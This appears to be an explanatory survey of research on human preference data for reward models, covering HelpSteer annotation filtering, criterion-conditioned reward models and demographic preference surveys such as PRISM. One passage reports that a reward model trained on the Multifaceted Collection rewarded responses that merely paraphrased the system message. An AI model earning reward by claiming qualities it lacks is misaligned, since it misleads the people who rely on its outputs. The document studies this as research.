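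Correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same measurement. Their correlation of 0.943 means that they share about 89% of their variance. If one annotator's score has a reliability of 0.79, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.92 (3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79)), so two such averages with unrelated errors could correlate by at most about 0.92, even if they measured the same quality. The observed correlation is slightly higher, probably because the same annotators gave both scores and made the same errors in each. The definitions also overlap, since a response that fails to do what the prompt asked loses points on both scales.

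The earlier dataset, HelpSteer, shows a similar pattern. Correctness alone has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, which means it explains 72.7% of the variance. The HelpSteer researchers report that all four attributes explain 73.0% and present this as a comprehensive account of what makes a response helpful, but coherence, complexity and verbosity add only about 0.3 percentage points.

The five scores therefore amount to roughly one measure of overall quality, a coherence score that seldom varies, and two measures of style. The style scores are the most useful for studying how preferences differ between people, because readers can agree that a response is long but disagree about whether that is good. HelpSteer2 interprets the near-zero correlation between verbosity and helpfulness as a sign that length had little influence on its annotators, and describes this as good for training.

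Annotators with opposite tastes in length would produce the same correlation, because their preferences would cancel out. Zhang and colleagues examined HelpSteer2's unfiltered annotations and identified length as the likely cause of disagreement more often than any other factor, so it probably did influence many annotators, but in different directions. The best length also varies from prompt to prompt, which would weaken the correlation even if all annotators had the same taste.

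The disputed pairs also suggest that the list is missing attributes. Zhang and colleagues named formatting, such as the use of headings and lists, as a likely cause of the disagreement in 32% of their HelpSteer2 sample, and aesthetic taste in 22%. None of the five scales measures either directly. Complexity, which has its own scale, was a likely cause in only 10%.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* released direct comparisons of the same pairs of responses, collected alongside the scores. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A five-point scale may be too coarse to register small differences, or the annotators may have valued something the scores did not capture.

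### How quality control removed the disagreement

Much of the rise in agreement came from choosing which annotations to keep. Up to five people scored each response, and the researchers kept only the scores of the three who agreed most. Scale AI reviewed the work and removed annotations from people whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. During collection, the researchers and Scale AI also clarified the guidelines, for example on how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.

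Suppose half of all annotators would give the short necklace answer a 4 for helpfulness and the other half a 1. The first three scores might be 4, 4 and 1. They differ by three points, so two more annotators score the answer. If they give 1 and 4, the researchers keep the three 4s, and the dataset records a unanimous 4. If both give 1, it records a unanimous 1. Any five scores with only two possible values must include three that match, so this procedure would make an evenly divided population appear to agree perfectly on every response. It would do the same if annotators chose between the two scores at random.

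Real annotators use all five points of the scale, so the effect in HelpSteer2 was less extreme. Even so, the final figure of 0.791 mostly measures agreement among people the researchers selected for agreeing. The first figure, 0.465, better reflects how much annotators differed, although it was lowered partly by misunderstandings that clearer guidelines later resolved.

Removing people who consistently disagree with others can do more damage, because they include people with a stable minority taste. Suppose 80% of annotators choose short answers 90% of the time and the other 20% choose them 10% of the time. On pairs that differ only in length, a majority annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 69% of the time, and a minority annotator 31%. Someone who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time, so a rule based on agreement would remove the minority before the coin-tosser. In a real project,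 pairs that differ in correctness would raise everybody's agreement and narrow the gap. Showing annotators the same pair twice would be a fairer test of whether they are careful, since both groups would repeat their choices far more often than the coin-tosser.

The HelpSteer2 researchers filtered the data because noisy annotations could make it harder for a reward model to learn what deserves a high score. They explain the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise, since annotators can also differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences".

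Their reason for filtering is strongest for correctness. If three annotators check a date and two don't, the majority is more likely to be right, and the dissenting scores add little. But the researchers filtered on helpfulness, an overall verdict that includes each person's taste in length and style. Zhang and colleagues also attributed far fewer of the disputed pairs to errors in the responses than to length, which does not suggest that carelessness was the main cause of disagreement.

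One comparison suggests that careful annotation improved the reward models. Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. However, the datasets also have different prompts and responses, and stronger models wrote the responses in HelpSteer2, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to filtering. RewardBench also has only one correct choice per pair, so it cannot show whether filtering removed legitimate disagreement.

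Zhang and colleagues compared training methods on the unfiltered annotations. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes predicted individual annotators' choices with 68.3% accuracy, and one trained on every vote, including dissenting ones, was only slightly lower at 67.8%. They also trained a model to predict how annotators' helpfulness scores would spread across the five points, which requires unfiltered scores. It distinguished a strongly disputed pair from one on which people agreed about 65% of the time, compared with 48% to 49% for ordinary reward models. Its accuracy in predicting annotators' choices was slightly lower, at 65.9%.

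The filtering matters most for estimating the weights w_gk, which measure how much each group values each attribute. The final scores are averages over the annotators who remained, so they describe a response well but do not show what each annotator preferred. The original project had much of the necessary information. It collected three sets of scores for each of 21,362 responses from 1,000 annotators, or about 64 responses (32 pairs) per person. That could be enough to estimate a few weights for each annotator, or for groups of similar annotators. Zhang and colleagues have since released the individual annotations, with support from the dataset's creators. To estimate personal weights from them, a researcher would also need to know which scores came from the same annotator.

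### What later datasets and reward models kept

NVIDIA's researchers soon found they could drop four of the five attributes. In October 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reported that a model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five attributes. The difference is small, but the simpler model also needs no weights and has no conflicts between attributes. The study's best model scored 94.1% and was made by training the helpfulness-only version further on comparisons. Newer models have since scored higher. The result fits the correlations above, because if the helpfulness score already contains almost everything in the correctness score, predicting both adds little. RewardBench also does not test separate groups of readers, so it could not measure any benefit from keeping style scores that those groups might weigh differently.

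The guidelines for the new comparisons told annotators how to rank the attributes, so annotators who followed them applied NVIDIA's priorities instead of their own. Instruction-following came first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two responses were otherwise tied, annotators were to prefer the shorter one.

Under the guidelines, annotators also had to score a matter of personal preference as "slightly better", which counts as +1 or −1. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to zero. The researchers excluded such pairs, 22% of the total, as low-confidence data. Pairs on which annotators split over taste were therefore among the most likely to be removed. Together with the earlier steps, the exclusion raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878.

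The next release replaced most of the scores with text. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3* that fixed dimensions may not capture everything a reader notices, and that a low correctness score doesn't show where the error is in a response thousands of words long. They asked annotators to write 2 to 10 sentences about each response, beginning with a statement that it was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Those five phrases preserve the helpfulness scale, but correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity no longer have scales. Annotators can now mention formatting, tone or anything else the old list left out.

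The rules for handling disagreement changed much less. The HelpSteer3 researchers recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries, a far more varied group than HelpSteer2's. They assigned three to five people to each task "to reduce subjectivity", kept the three whose helpfulness judgments agreed most, and removed cases in which those three still differed widely. On inspection, they found that when one annotator rates a response slightly helpful and four rate it perfectly helpful, the outlier tends to be mistaken. They kept three comments instead of one because people who agree on the overall grade may point out different problems. The dataset can therefore contain different reasons for the same grade, though it seldom contains opposite grades for the same response. NVIDIA followed it with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference data that also covers diverse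 tasks and languages.

Researchers still use multi-attribute reward models. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internal workings of reward models, compares ArmoRM with a Skywork model that outputs a single score. Both models process text through 32 successive layers. The researchers measured how far through these layers the score gap between two responses reached half its final size. The Skywork model consistently reached this point about 90% of the way through, while ArmoRM reached it earlier on average but varied much more between pairs of responses. The researchers attribute the difference to ArmoRM's multiple attributes and gating network, but the two models also differ in other ways, so comparing one model of each kind cannot confirm the cause.

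Researchers have also used ArmoRM's scores to simulate disagreement between people. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combined pairs of the 19 scores, such as honesty and verbosity, to represent different preferences. It trained language models on some combinations and evaluated them on five attributes, three of which were not used in training. This tests whether a training method still works when the weights change. It is weaker evidence about real people, because the simulated users never disagree about how honest or verbose a response is, and their preferences depend only on the 19 attributes.

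## Experiments that state the preference in the prompt

A HelpSteer2 score describes a response once, for every reader. Several research teams have instead written the reader's standard into the prompt and trained or tested models on judging by it. The same two responses can then appear in the data under different stated criteria, with a different winner each time. If x is the prompt, z the criterion and y the response, the reward becomes r(x, z, y), and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

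P(a preferred to b | z) = σ(r(x, z, a) − r(x, z, b))

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of response pairs in which the better response depends on the stated criterion. One pair answers a prompt for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A mentions vitamin C, fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. Response B covers sales, market reach and supply chains. A should win if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and B if it is the economic impact on the food industry.

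Suppose a reward model ignores the criterion and scores A at 1.5 and B at 1.2. It chooses A under both criteria and is right once. A model that uses the criterion might give A 2.0 and B 0.5 under the first criterion, then A 0.4 and B 1.9 under the second. A's score minus B's goes from +1.5 to −1.5, and the predicted probability of choosing A falls from 82% to 18%. In a dataset made up only of such reversals, a model that ignores the criterion gets 50%, so accuracy above 50% shows that the criterion affected a model's judgments.

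### Inferring the context and judging within it

Pitis and colleagues note that two annotators typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and they attribute much of the disagreement to missing context. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. They propose first identifying the context, by asking for it or inferring it, and then deciding which response is better in that context. A developer who has separate preferences for each context can also choose how to combine them, whereas Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by the Borda count.

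They support the proposal with an upper bound on the error. Let Δ be the true reward gap between two responses to prompt x, averaged over the possible contexts, and let Δ_z be the gap in context z. The probability of that context given the prompt is p(z | x). A hat marks the model's estimate of each quantity. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

The first sum is the model's error when it is given the context. The second is the error from assigning the wrong probabilities to contexts, and a mistake there adds more to the bound when the model predicts a large gap. Pitis and colleagues derive the bound by adding and subtracting Σ_z p(z | x) Δ̂_z inside the left-hand side and applying the triangle inequality.

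If there is one true context c and the model guesses ĉ, the bound simplifies to

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

In the necklace question, if the reader is standing in a shop, the true gap in favour of the short answer is 2.2. Given that context, the model predicts 1.7, an error of 0.5. Without that context, it wrongly infers that the reader is at home with plenty of time and predicts −1.5. The wrong inference adds 3.2, so the bound is 3.7, which here equals the actual error.

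A developer can shift the difficulty between inferring the context and judging the responses. With no context, all the error is in the judging. With a context such as "the preferred response is the second one", judging is trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as knowing which response is preferred. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth, and that people could need less data to label contexts than to label comparisons, because there are fewer plausible contexts than possible responses.

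The bound does not establish either claim. It holds for any division into contexts, including useless ones, and an upper bound does not prove that splitting the judgment reduces the error. It also assumes the true context is known, so a developer still needs evidence about what the people concerned want.

### How GPT-4 Turbo made the reversals

Pitis and colleagues named their dataset Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). Luo and colleagues, who use it to test learned dimensions of preference, refer to its "annotated samples", which a reader could easily take for human judgments. The annotator was the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which also wrote the criteria and the responses. The researchers made the data in five steps:

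1. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback and removed those with an explicitly correct answer, which left 42,000.
2. For each prompt, they gave GPT-4 Turbo six categories drawn from a list of 40 that GPT-4 had written, such as humour, scientific rigour and legal compliance. The model wrote two specific criteria from different categories, avoiding direct opposites such as "short" and "detailed". It then wrote one response to win under each criterion.
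3. GPT-4 Turbo checked its own proposals against five requirements and rejected the failures. About 32,000 paired prompts remained.
4. For each criterion, it wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implies the criterion without stating it. For the pizza essay, one scenario describes a student working on a nutrition project and the other a student entering a business competition.
5. It checked the scenarios too. The researchers dropped a pair if either half failed, which left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing.

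The researchers then judged 100 items with criteria and 100 with scenarios themselves, without seeing the labels, and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 97% and 95% respectively. This is good evidence that the labels follow from the criteria, though the researchers had deliberately made the judgments easy.

One of the five requirements was that a nontrivial portion of people would adopt each criterion. GPT-4 Turbo, not a sample of people, judged whether a proposal met this requirement. The model was also supposed to accept only high-quality responses, but both pizza responses are one paragraph long when the prompt specifies five paragraphs. A reader who cares most about whether a response follows instructions might reject both.

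### How often models followed the criterion

Pitis and colleagues tested existing reward models and general language models acting as judges. They also fine-tuned Mistral RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on RPR and UltraFeedback data. They used one criterion and one scenario, chosen at random, from each training pair. The table shows the percentage of RPR test labels that some of these models predicted correctly.

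| Model | No context | Criterion stated | Scenario stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 51.8 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral RM, 7B | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

Every model did better with a criterion than without one, including reward models not designed to read criteria. Scenarios were harder because the model has to work out what the reader wants. GPT-4 Turbo failed to reproduce about a tenth of its own labels with criteria and a quarter with scenarios. This may be partly because it scored each response separately in the test and the researchers broke ties at random.

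Fine-tuning removed most of the errors. It also helped a reward model with only 2 billion parameters, raising its accuracy with criteria from 76.1% to 96.8%. The test prompts were new, but GPT-4 Turbo had written the training and test items by the same procedure, so some of the gain may come from learning that procedure. Accuracy on material from another project rose less, from 67.9% to 78.7% for Mistral RM.

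Two adversarial criteria showed that models can ignore the criterion in the prompt, a weakness that RPR had not exposed. One described the conversation as a game of nonsense and called for random ratings, so a model following it would match the dataset's labels half the time. Prometheus-2, a model built to judge by stated criteria, still matched 87.6% of the labels in Preference Bench. Mistral RM matched 80.8% before fine-tuning and 54.2% afterwards.

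The other criterion asked for bad examples and told the judge to rate poor responses higher. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, the fine-tuned model agreed with 77.2% of users' choices when it had no context. With the reversed criterion, agreement fell to 51.8%, whereas following the criterion perfectly would have lowered it to about 23%. Llama 3 Instruct with 70 billion parameters did better, at 35.2%. A model can therefore follow ordinary criteria in RPR and still apply its usual standard of quality when a criterion conflicts with it.

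These models date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since designed harder tests with different sources of labels. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduces RABench, a test for reward models that receive a principle in ordinary language, which may list several criteria in order of priority. The aim is for models to apply principles outside their training data, including ones stated more vaguely or more precisely than those they were trained on.

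PrincipleBench, from *RLBFF* (2025), has human labels. Its 487 samples use HelpSteer3-Preference annotators' judgments about specific faults, such as repetition, missing information or awkward formatting. In each sample, one response satisfies the principle and the other does not. To avoid errors, the researchers kept a label only if all three annotators agreed. This makes the benchmark a cleaner test of whether a reward model follows a stated principle, but it removes cases in which people disagree about what counts as awkward or irrelevant.

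*Multi-Crit* (2025) comes closer to the RPR design, with human judgments. Annotators compared the same two responses under several criteria, and the benchmark records the winner for each. It tests judges that handle images as well as text and measures, among other things, whether a judge recognises when two criteria favour different responses. An overall accuracy score can hide a failure to recognise these conflicts. If two criteria favour the same response in 80% of pairs, a judge that always gives the same verdict for both can reach 90% accuracy while missing every conflict.

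Some reward models receive examples of a person's earlier choices instead of a written criterion. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test that reverses those choices, leaves the responses unchanged, and measures how often the model's prediction flips. The test includes only cases that the model first got right and in which the reversed history implies the opposite preference for every compatible user. If a model was right because it predicted the popular answer, its prediction will not flip. The dataset's rules determine which users are compatible, so this test also measures sensitivity to the stated preference, not whether the rules describe real people.

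### Training on thousands of system messages

Chatbot developers usually state standing preferences in a system message, an instruction that precedes the user's prompt. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, trained a language model to follow many different system messages. Their early experiments suggested that open models were poor at this, and they attributed the weakness to training with a single generic message such as "You are a helpful assistant".

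The researchers chose four dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. They divided these into 18 subdimensions and wrote descriptions of 107 values, from "concise" to "admits limitations". GPT-4 Turbo used these descriptions as examples to write new combinations of four values, one per dimension, for each of 65,653 prompts. It turned three combinations per prompt into system messages and wrote a response to suit each. The dataset, the Multifaceted Collection, contains 196,956 system messages and nearly 800,000 value descriptions.

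Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Janus, to write the responses. They also trained a reward model on comparisons in which the preferred response was written for the stated message and the other for a different message. When they used the reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, the average rating from GPT-4 Turbo rose from 4.14 to 4.28 out of 5.

Further experiments showed that the reward model could reward responses that simply paraphrased the system message. Additional training on general helpfulness data prevented this. When criteria are stated in the prompt, a response can be rewarded for mentioning a quality it doesn't have, and a comparison of two sensible answers may not reveal the problem.

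For the main test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new system messages for each of 315 prompts from existing benchmarks. The researchers found little overlap in wording with the training messages and described the preferences as unseen. However, the same model wrote both sets using the same four dimensions, so the test covers new combinations and phrasings better than new kinds of preference.

Korean undergraduates checked the test items and found that 70% of the reference answers satisfied both the prompt and the system message, 23.7% satisfied only the prompt, and 6.3% were poor. The researchers removed only 24 of the 945 items, so most of the answers that satisfied only the prompt stayed in the test.

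Students then compared responses from Janus with those of other models, using rubrics and a reference answer written by GPT-4 Turbo. Janus won, or tied with both responses good, in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4. These results are evidence that Janus satisfied the system messages, but they don't show which responses the students would have wanted for themselves.

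Part of Janus's advantage came from training on tailored responses rather than from reading preferences. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 Turbo gave 3.88 to a version trained on generally helpful responses, 4.01 to a version trained on the tailored responses, and 4.17 to the full version. Only the full version was trained with system messages, so the tailored responses alone accounted for almost half of the improvement. Janus's scores also fell only slightly when the system message was left out at test time.

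Pitis and colleagues used the same material for a stricter test. They paired the reference answers to two system messages for the same prompt, so the preferred answer depends on the message. Without the message, their models scored between 49.6% and 57.3%. With it, the models not fine-tuned on RPR scored between 56.4% and 68.7%.

### Target scores in the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) stated preferences as numbers. It used existing reward models to score each training response for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and added the scores to the response's prompt. A language model then learned to produce responses that matched the scores. SteerLM uses a similar method with attribute ratings.

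Few responses in the training data scored high on several qualities at once. Yang and colleagues therefore had the trained model write 20,000 responses aimed at high scores, removed those that scored low on every quality, and trained the model on the rest.

A user gives each quality a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and a formula converts the weights into target scores. With N qualities, a weight of at least 1/N sets the target to the highest score in the training data. A smaller weight w sets the target N × w of the way from the lowest score to the highest. If a user weights helpfulness at 0.7 and humour at 0.3, the prompt contains the maximum score for helpfulness and a humour score 60% of the way up the scale.

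This formula treats indifference as dislike. A user who gives humour a weight of 0 because it doesn't matter to them gets a prompt that requests the lowest humour score. The method has no way to record that either a funny or a serious answer would do.

The text experiments used six rewards across two tasks, with at most three at a time. The researchers tested new weightings of those rewards but not new criteria, which would have required another reward model. In a two-reward experiment, their method used between 54 and 153 hours of GPU time, while training separate models for five weightings took 1,477 hours. Their method also achieved better combinations of scores, but the scores came from reward models, and no humans judged the responses.

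| | RPR | Multifaceted Collection | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the preference | A criterion or scenario | A system message combining four values | A target score for each reward |
| Number | Two criteria and two scenarios per prompt | 196,956 messages | Six text rewards |
| Source | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, from 107 values written by researchers | Existing reward models |
| New in the test | Prompts and their criteria | Combinations of values | Weightings |

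### Whether the criterion matches what people want

These experiments show that a model can learn to follow a preference stated in its prompt. To serve a particular group, a developer also has to know which preference to state, and a wrong one can be worse than none. As noted earlier, younger annotators chose short answers 58% of the time. Suppose a developer states that a young reader wants a short answer, and the model follows this perfectly by predicting a 90% chance that the reader will choose the short one. Its expected loss is then 1.48 bits per comparison, compared with 1 bit if it had predicted 50%. Prompts that describe a person's demographic traits carry the same risk if the model infers too much from them.

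Pitis and colleagues tested guessed criteria on 1,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. They first gave GPT-4 the prompt and both responses, but not the vote, and had it write the most likely criterion. This raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%, while the other models gained between 1.0 and 8.4 percentage points. When they also told GPT-4 which response the user had preferred, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose to 90.9%.

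The second set of criteria may reveal the answer, in which case 90.9% overstates what an honest description of the user's wishes would achieve. Even so, the small gain from the first set suggests that identifying the criterion was a larger obstacle than applying it, meaning that the second sum in the bound was the larger problem.

A persistent user profile could supply the missing context for many prompts. In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the RPR test set as five different users would, each described in a paragraph. Without a profile, the fine-tuned reward model matched 52.8% of the labels on average. This rose to 63.7% with profiles that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with profiles inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the original profiles. Profiles inferred from 32 choices raised accuracy from 31.3% to 76.4% for one user, but only from 53.0% to 60.5%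 for another.

The five users were synthetic. The researchers picked winners at random in sets of 20 pairs, had GPT-4 Turbo describe somebody who would make those choices, and selected five profiles that led to different choices often enough. This is a reasonable way to test whether a short text can summarise many choices, but it doesn't measure how common such users are. Real members of a group may be less consistent than a language model applying a profile.

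In their one comparison with real populations, Lee and colleagues used survey questions answered by people in the United States and Japan. Although Janus could follow thousands of system messages, its default distribution of answers was further from the human one than that of the model it started from. The shift was only about half as large as in a conventionally trained version.

### Criteria written by language models

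Shen and colleagues object that writing criteria for prompts is laborious, but GPT-4 Turbo did nearly all of this writing for both RPR and the Multifaceted Collection. The researchers still had to guide it, though. When Lee and colleagues let the model generate preferences freely for ten prompts, some were irrelevant, such as an interest in nutrition for a maths problem about apples. The four dimensions and hand-written examples gave them more control. They wrote 107 value descriptions and 50 sample system messages, which is little work for a dataset of this size.

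*OpenRubrics* (2025) starts from existing comparisons. A language model sees the chosen and rejected responses and writes a rubric, or list of criteria, that distinguishes them. The researchers keep a rubric only if judging by it reproduces the recorded choice, but this doesn't show that the annotator used those criteria. An annotator may have chosen the short necklace answer for its brevity, while the rubric lists neutral tone, and either criterion would lead to the same choice. If the recorded choice is a majority vote, the filter also discards rubrics that would explain the minority's view.

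*RubricBench* (2026) compares model-written rubrics with human-written ones. For each of 1,147 comparisons, annotators wrote rubrics based strictly on the instructions in the prompt. Judgments were less accurate with model-written rubrics than with human ones, a gap of 27%. Adding more human rubrics kept helping, while adding more model-written ones soon helped less. The gap also indicates that the judges used the rubrics they were given, since otherwise it would not have mattered who wrote them.

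*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medical questions from OpenAI's HealthBench. The language model Qwen3-14B captured some of the general intent of human-written rubrics but missed detailed clinical criteria. Showing it rubrics for similar questions brought its own rubrics closer to the human ones, more so than showing it random examples. This reduces the labour but requires rubrics that people have already written. The comparison measures similarity in wording and meaning, so a useful criterion that the human experts had not thought of would lower the score.

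Language models can therefore produce criteria cheaply, but these tests do not support fully replacing people with them. RubricBench is a comparatively easy test of how well a model can represent a group's preferences, because its human rubrics contain only what the instructions require. People who prefer two sentences to two pages often do not say so in the prompt, so a language model has to guess, and a developer can check the guess only by asking them or observing what they choose.

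## Surveys that link preferences to personal traits

To find out whether a group prefers short answers, a developer can ask its members or record their choices and personal traits. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did both with 1,500 participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

### How PRISM works

Participants first completed a survey about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, country and experience with language models. They also described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for an ideal AI system. They then used sliders to rate the importance of attributes of such a system, including factuality, fluency, creativity and whether it reflects their values.

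In the second stage, participants talked to language models. Most held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that represented their values, and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it. The highest-rated model continued the conversation. Afterwards, participants rated how well that model's first answer had done on the attributes from the survey, and how much each attribute had influenced their choice.

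The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, each linked to a participant's profile. Sessions averaged 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour. Kirk and colleagues matched their UK and US samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and recruited elsewhere through 33 country-specific studies. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leans White, Western and educated.

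PRISM provides little evidence about length, which *Diverging Preferences* identified as the most common likely cause of disagreement. Kirk and colleagues told the models to write responses of about 50 words so that length would not influence the ratings. PRISM is also hard to use for estimating the weights in a multi-attribute reward model, because this requires attribute scores for both the winning and the losing response, and participants gave them only for the winner.

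### Stated and observed preferences

Participants' survey answers only weakly predicted their later ratings of how well the winning answer did on each attribute and why they chose it. In the survey, most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about whether a system should reflect their own values (average 54, standard deviation 26). After a conversation, the attributes on which the winning answer had done well were mostly the ones participants gave as reasons for choosing it, with safety the main exception.

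Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation between stated importance and choices. The correlation would also be weak even if people knew exactly what they wanted. When nearly everyone calls factuality very important, the small remaining differences cannot predict much. An attribute can also matter a great deal to someone without affecting a particular choice, as when all four answers are equally accurate. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that people misreport their preferences, but it does mean a developer should check whether stated importance predicts choices before using it as a weight.

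The survey also had a box for other attributes, which 332 participants used. Some wanted a system that seems human, and others wanted one that makes clear it is an AI. An average importance score for "human-like" would hide this disagreement. Several participants asked for short or blunt answers, but they could not have used the sliders to request brevity.

### Group differences in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether participants' traits predicted the topic. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men, participants aged 55 and over were more likely than the youngest participants to discuss elections, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than those from the US. Of the 638 estimated effects, 73 were statistically significant at the 1% level, compared with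 about six expected by chance.

The effects were real but small. Traits and conversation type together explained 3% of the variance in topic choice on average, and 11% for the most predictable topic, managing relationships. These figures measure what people ask about, not which answers they prefer.

Preferences between models varied by region too. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of winning against three randomly chosen others, compared with 25% if people had picked at random. Participants would therefore have preferred another model more than half the time.

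### Groups that score the same response differently

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined profile labels with attribute labels. Ali, Kocak and colleagues presented an earlier account of the project, *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, at a 2025 workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts related to gender. The researchers generated the responses with a model that had no safety filtering so that participants would see some objectionable ones.

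Men rated the responses 18% less toxic and 20.9% less biased than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Participants aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did. These percentages are probably changes in odds, because the statistical model behind them estimates the odds of a higher rating. An 18% reduction in odds would lower a 50% chance of calling a response toxic to 45%. With equal numbers of men and women, knowing an annotator's gender would then remove about 0.002 bits of uncertainty about whether they would call a response toxic.

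These differences still matter for multi-attribute reward models, which usually give every group the same attribute scores. If a developer averages men's and women's toxicity scores and then fits separate weights for each group, the averaging has already removed part of the difference between them.

Differences within groups were much larger. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.38 for toxicity among both women and men. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Ali and colleagues also report disagreement in 85.3% of cases, but they counted any difference on the five-point scale, and three people choosing points at random would disagree 96% of the time.

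Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote text that scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than text from models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings wrote text that scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than text from models trained on conservatives' ratings. But GPT-4o-mini assigned all these scores, so they reflect that model's standards. Conservatives had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberals had, and they might also have given higher scores to the text that GPT-4o-mini marked down.

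How the ratings were combined had a larger effect than which group gave them. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for responses on which all raters agreed. Averaging each response's ratings reduced it by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. Since averaging and majority voting both leave one label per response, the number of labels cannot explain the gap between them. The average preserves some of the strength of a minority's objection, which a majority vote discards.

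### Preferences that similar responses hide

A profile label can explain a choice only if the responses differ in a way that people with different profiles disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that mentions their faith, and others a secular one. If every response on offer is secular, the choices won't show this difference, and religion will appear not to predict preferences.

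Researchers surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. When four responses were sampled from one model in the usual way, they included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Prompting a model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

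They also tried to train models on PRISM's prompts to favour each kind of value. With PRISM's original responses, the trained models did little better than chance against the untrained ones. With the more varied responses, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o picked the preferred response in all of these comparisons, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the responses but doesn't measure any group's preferences. Still, it suggests that weak trait effects in PRISM may be partly due to how similar the responses were.

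Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the more varied responses to collect the Community Alignment Dataset. Its annotators came from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

| | PRISM | US–Germany study | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 1,095 | 3,603 |
| Judgments | 68,371 scored responses | 27,375 attribute ratings | 233,319 comparisons |
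| Amount per person | 19 comparisons (median) | 5 responses | 67 comparisons (median) |
| People per prompt | 1 | 3.1 on average per response | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Attribute scores | For the winning response | Five per response | None, but written reasons for 44% of comparisons |

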